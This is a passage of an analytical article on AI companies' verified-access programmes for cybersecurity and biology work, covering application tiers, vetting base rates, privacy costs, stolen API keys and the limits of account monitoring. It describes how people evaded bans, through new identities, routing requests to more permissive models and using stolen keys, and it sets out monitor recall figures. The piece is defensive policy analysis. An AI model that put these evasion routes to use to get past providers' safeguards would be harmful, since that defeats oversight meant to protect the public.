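| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
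| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and confirms that it uses certain security measures, such as replacing its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of real testing work, such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

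Message screening continues after approval. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent stay banned at every level, and approved users may still run into false positives.

Anthropic began offering restricted access to its strongest cyber models through Project Glasswing, which gave organisations Claude Mythos Preview to test their own defences. The project started with about 50 participants and added 150 in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

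OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April 2026 it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. The newsletter also reports that Claude's safeguards blocked a researcher one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon.

### Verified access for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for these professionals and had enrolled the first participants.

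OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model that helps with tasks such as designing experiments and analysing proteins. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation that wants access must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit use to approved users in a secure environment. The model was available only to US business customers in April, but eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply since 11 September. A separate scheme, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's mainline models for biology. Applicants must describe their organisation and what they plan to do.

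Vetting works by lowering the base rate of attackers. Suppose 100,000 people want help with dual-use biology and 100 of them are attackers. If the company approves 60% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers, the approved group contains 59,940 honest people and five attackers. The share of attackers falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 12,000, so the company can reasonably block far less of what this group asks. But it also turns away 39,960 honest people.

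### Privacy and exclusion

In return, users of these programmes must place a lot of trust in the provider. Anthropic normally requires people in its cyber programme to let it retain their data, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. Scientists have a further worry, because a grant application contains ideas that a rival could steal. Anthropic wrote in its September report that researchers accidentally disclose secrets with defensive value. It also passed its findings on the chikungunya case to government authorities, which a scientist working for a foreign state could fairly call spying.

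The same case shows why Anthropic wants to keep data. The platform's operators used a service that retained nothing, which hid the content of their requests. A company could be less intrusive by deleting conversations and keeping only account records, such as login locations and payment details, but those records wouldn't reveal a project that someone had split into harmless-looking pieces.

Independent researchers can get only the lowest level of Anthropic's cyber access, and access to GPT-Rosalind is for organisations. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research, but it offers relief only to select institutions that have service agreements with it. A small laboratory in a poor country may do equally careful work without a contract or a compliance department. Scientists in countries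 that Anthropic doesn't serve have no permitted way to use its models. If honest scientists in those countries hide their location to get access, a hidden location becomes weaker evidence against any user.

Some of the rules accommodate smaller applicants. A security firm without accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with one recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Biology has no equally simple public record of good conduct. Companies could let a university or public-health agency vouch for a small laboratory, though the sponsor would then have to supervise its work.

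### Stolen accounts and public weights

Verification establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a key expires after seven days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. A thief who still has access to the victim's systems can steal the replacement too, so the company also needs to watch for sudden changes in what an account does. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access.

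Bans may not last long either. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks. The operator also changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic had shared its findings with the affected companies, which could help them recognise the operator, but a new identity makes that harder.

None of these checks work on a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run it on their own computers without an account. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a mass-surveillance system that ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect the finished system. Verified access can therefore protect only the abilities that restricted models have and public ones lack. If a public model catches up a year later, the checks will have delayed unrestricted access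 to those abilities by a year. After that, a safeguard has to be in the weights, as with the filtered biology models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

### Testing whether account checks find more

A count of banned accounts can't show that these measures catch harm that message screening misses, because many bans are for breaking rules about location or resale. Cybercrime offers better evidence because it has identifiable victims. A company could check whether the account monitor or the message classifier first flagged each account involved in a confirmed break-in. The useful number is how many accounts the monitor caught before the break-in when the classifier had passed every message.

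Biology has few confirmed attacks to learn from, so a company would have to stage some. It could hire testers to pursue harmless stand-in projects using only requests the classifier allows, and ask honest researchers to do similar work. Suppose the account monitor catches 30 of 50 staged projects and flags two of 200 honest researchers. Its recall is 60% and its false-positive rate is 1%. If one real user in 1,000 is an attacker, about 5.7% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.1% of blocks if the company blocked everyone who sent the same words. A flag would justify an investigation, but not an automatic ban. With only 200 honest researchers in the sample, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%, in which case only about 1.6% of flags would be correct.

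A company could test its verified-access programme by submitting applications with forged credentials, borrowed identities and real but unsuitable employers, and publishing how many its reviewers approve. It should also publish how many honest applicants the reviewers reject, broken down by country and type of institution. Otherwise it could score perfectly against impostors by approving only large companies it already knows.
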